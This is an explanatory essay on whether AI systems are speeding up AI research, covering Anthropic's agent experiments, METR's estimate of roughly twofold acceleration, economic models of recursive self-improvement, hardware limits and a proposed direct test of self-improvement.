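Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the weak-teacher problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. They closed 97% of the gap in performance between the teacher and a pupil trained on correct answers, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' solution worked very well on the test but did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products, so they had not found a general way to train a better model.

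*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a way to test agents on research questions that, like most, don't come with a score. The researchers gave agents the central question of a good AI paper that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have read the answer. The paper's authors then graded what the agents produced.

The researchers did this with two papers, giving the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on anyone who approaches their question differently. More capable models have come out since the study appeared in July 2026. Still, the study is better evidence about research than a count of lines of code,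 because the graders knew the problem well and did not work for the company that made the agents.

We would expect this from Ashby's method. An agent that can't measure each attempt has to judge which ideas are promising and when to give up on them.

Anthropic tried to measure that judgment too. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, then showed different models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

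This comparison favoured the models, because Anthropic had chosen moments when the human had done badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at correcting researchers' mistakes, but they cannot yet replace a researcher who is doing well.

### Has progress become faster?

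If AI is now helping to make better AI, new models should improve faster than earlier ones did. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the document, where it considered it plausible that the speedup had passed that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

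METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining its data and interviewing its employees. METR reported the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure combines scores from many tests. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

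Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR did the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the middle figures are right, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, and was 1.9 times as fast with it. AI would then have increased the speed of progress by about 60%, though the figures are uncertain enough to allow for a doubling.

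Some people closer to the evidence think the doubling has already happened. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic's August statement is therefore weak evidence about the current pace of progress.

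Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves readers to trust METR's judgment about data they can't see. Salvaggio notes that the report came out shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

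Hyperdimensional, a blog by an OpenAI employee, mentions another objection, that Anthropic's progress seems to come from its rapidly growing spending on computers. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computers for experiments, and more experiments could speed up progress even if final training runs were no larger than expected.

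Employees' impressions are inconclusive evidence of how much AI contributes. Those using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If everyone in a company did 12 times as much useful work, one might expect its models to improve much more than twice as fast. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or delays elsewhere hold up much of the extra work. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) called the answers weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

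### Does each improvement lead to another?

AI could double the pace of research once without making it keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the difference using *elasticities*, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. If a 10% increase in AI ability raises research output by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

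Suppose also that a 10% increase in research output raises AI ability by 8%, an elasticity of 0.8. Multiplying the two elasticities gives 0.4. An initial 10% gain in ability then leads to a further gain of about 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. The feedback makes the first improvement more valuable, but the further gains shrink toward zero unless people keep adding improvements of their own. If the two elasticities multiplied to more than one, each gain would be larger than the one before.

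In September, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues published what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. This does not conflict with METR's estimate, because even feedback that dies away can make progress considerably faster for a time.

They also distinguish "narrow" from "broad" improvement. A company that uses AI to raise its models' scores on tests of AI research might end up with models that are hardly better at other valuable work. METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, so it cannot rule this out.

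Hardware is another obstacle. An AI system can write a faster training program overnight, but a new chip needs a factory, and a new data centre needs electricity. Anthropic accepts that chips, power and network connections might limit progress more than intelligence does. However quickly a successor thinks, some of what it would have to learn also takes time outside the computer, such as what a drug does to people over several decades.

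AI can reduce some of these delays, for example by designing circuits, as AlphaEvolve did, or by replacing some physical tests with simulations. But an inaccurate simulation can give misleading results, and someone still has to build the circuit. METR reported no evidence of a serious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. These delays mostly limit how fast a maker can produce successors, without preventing it from producing a more able one.

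### Who is making the successor?

Companies now deliberately train models that are better than earlier ones at programming, mathematics and many other tasks, and the earlier models do a large share of the work. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. At present it is a whole company, including its researchers, models and computers. Hyperdimensional calls this "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input into its own production. For example, people used iron tools to make more iron, but people still ran the foundries.

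Much of the result still depends on people. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute at the end of November 2026 says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. McCandlish's account of METR's findings likewise says that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

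Anthropic estimates that setting direction, the part still left to people, makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. That part can still matter a lot, just as a bad plan can ruin a building even though the architect accounts for only a few of the hours that go into it. The human share could shrink, however, because the models' research judgment has also been improving.

*2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI means recursive self-improvement. The blog also reports that OpenAI has rated a newer model, Astra 6.2, as "High" in AI self-improvement, but this still needs confirmation. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, "High" meant that the model helps each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, so the rating doesn't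 imply that the model can build a better system on its own.

Merged code, hours of agent work and the share of tasks that Claude "leads" are the usual figures, and they measure how much AI takes part in the job, not whether it can do the job alone. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, more participation does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. Even if every task reached AL5, a company would know only that people had stopped helping, not that each new model was better than the last at building its successor.

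A direct test would give an AI system a fixed amount of computing power, data and time, and have it train a successor with no human help. The old system and its successor would then each train a new model with the same resources and starting materials. Outside examiners would compare the two new models on a wide range of problems that neither maker had seen. If the successor's model were clearly better, the successor would be better than the old system at building models, and repeating the test over several generations would show whether the gains were growing or shrinking. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a small comparison of this kind, between the full system and a version in which the original agent made all the changes, but it compared only scaffolds, with the same language model inside every agent.
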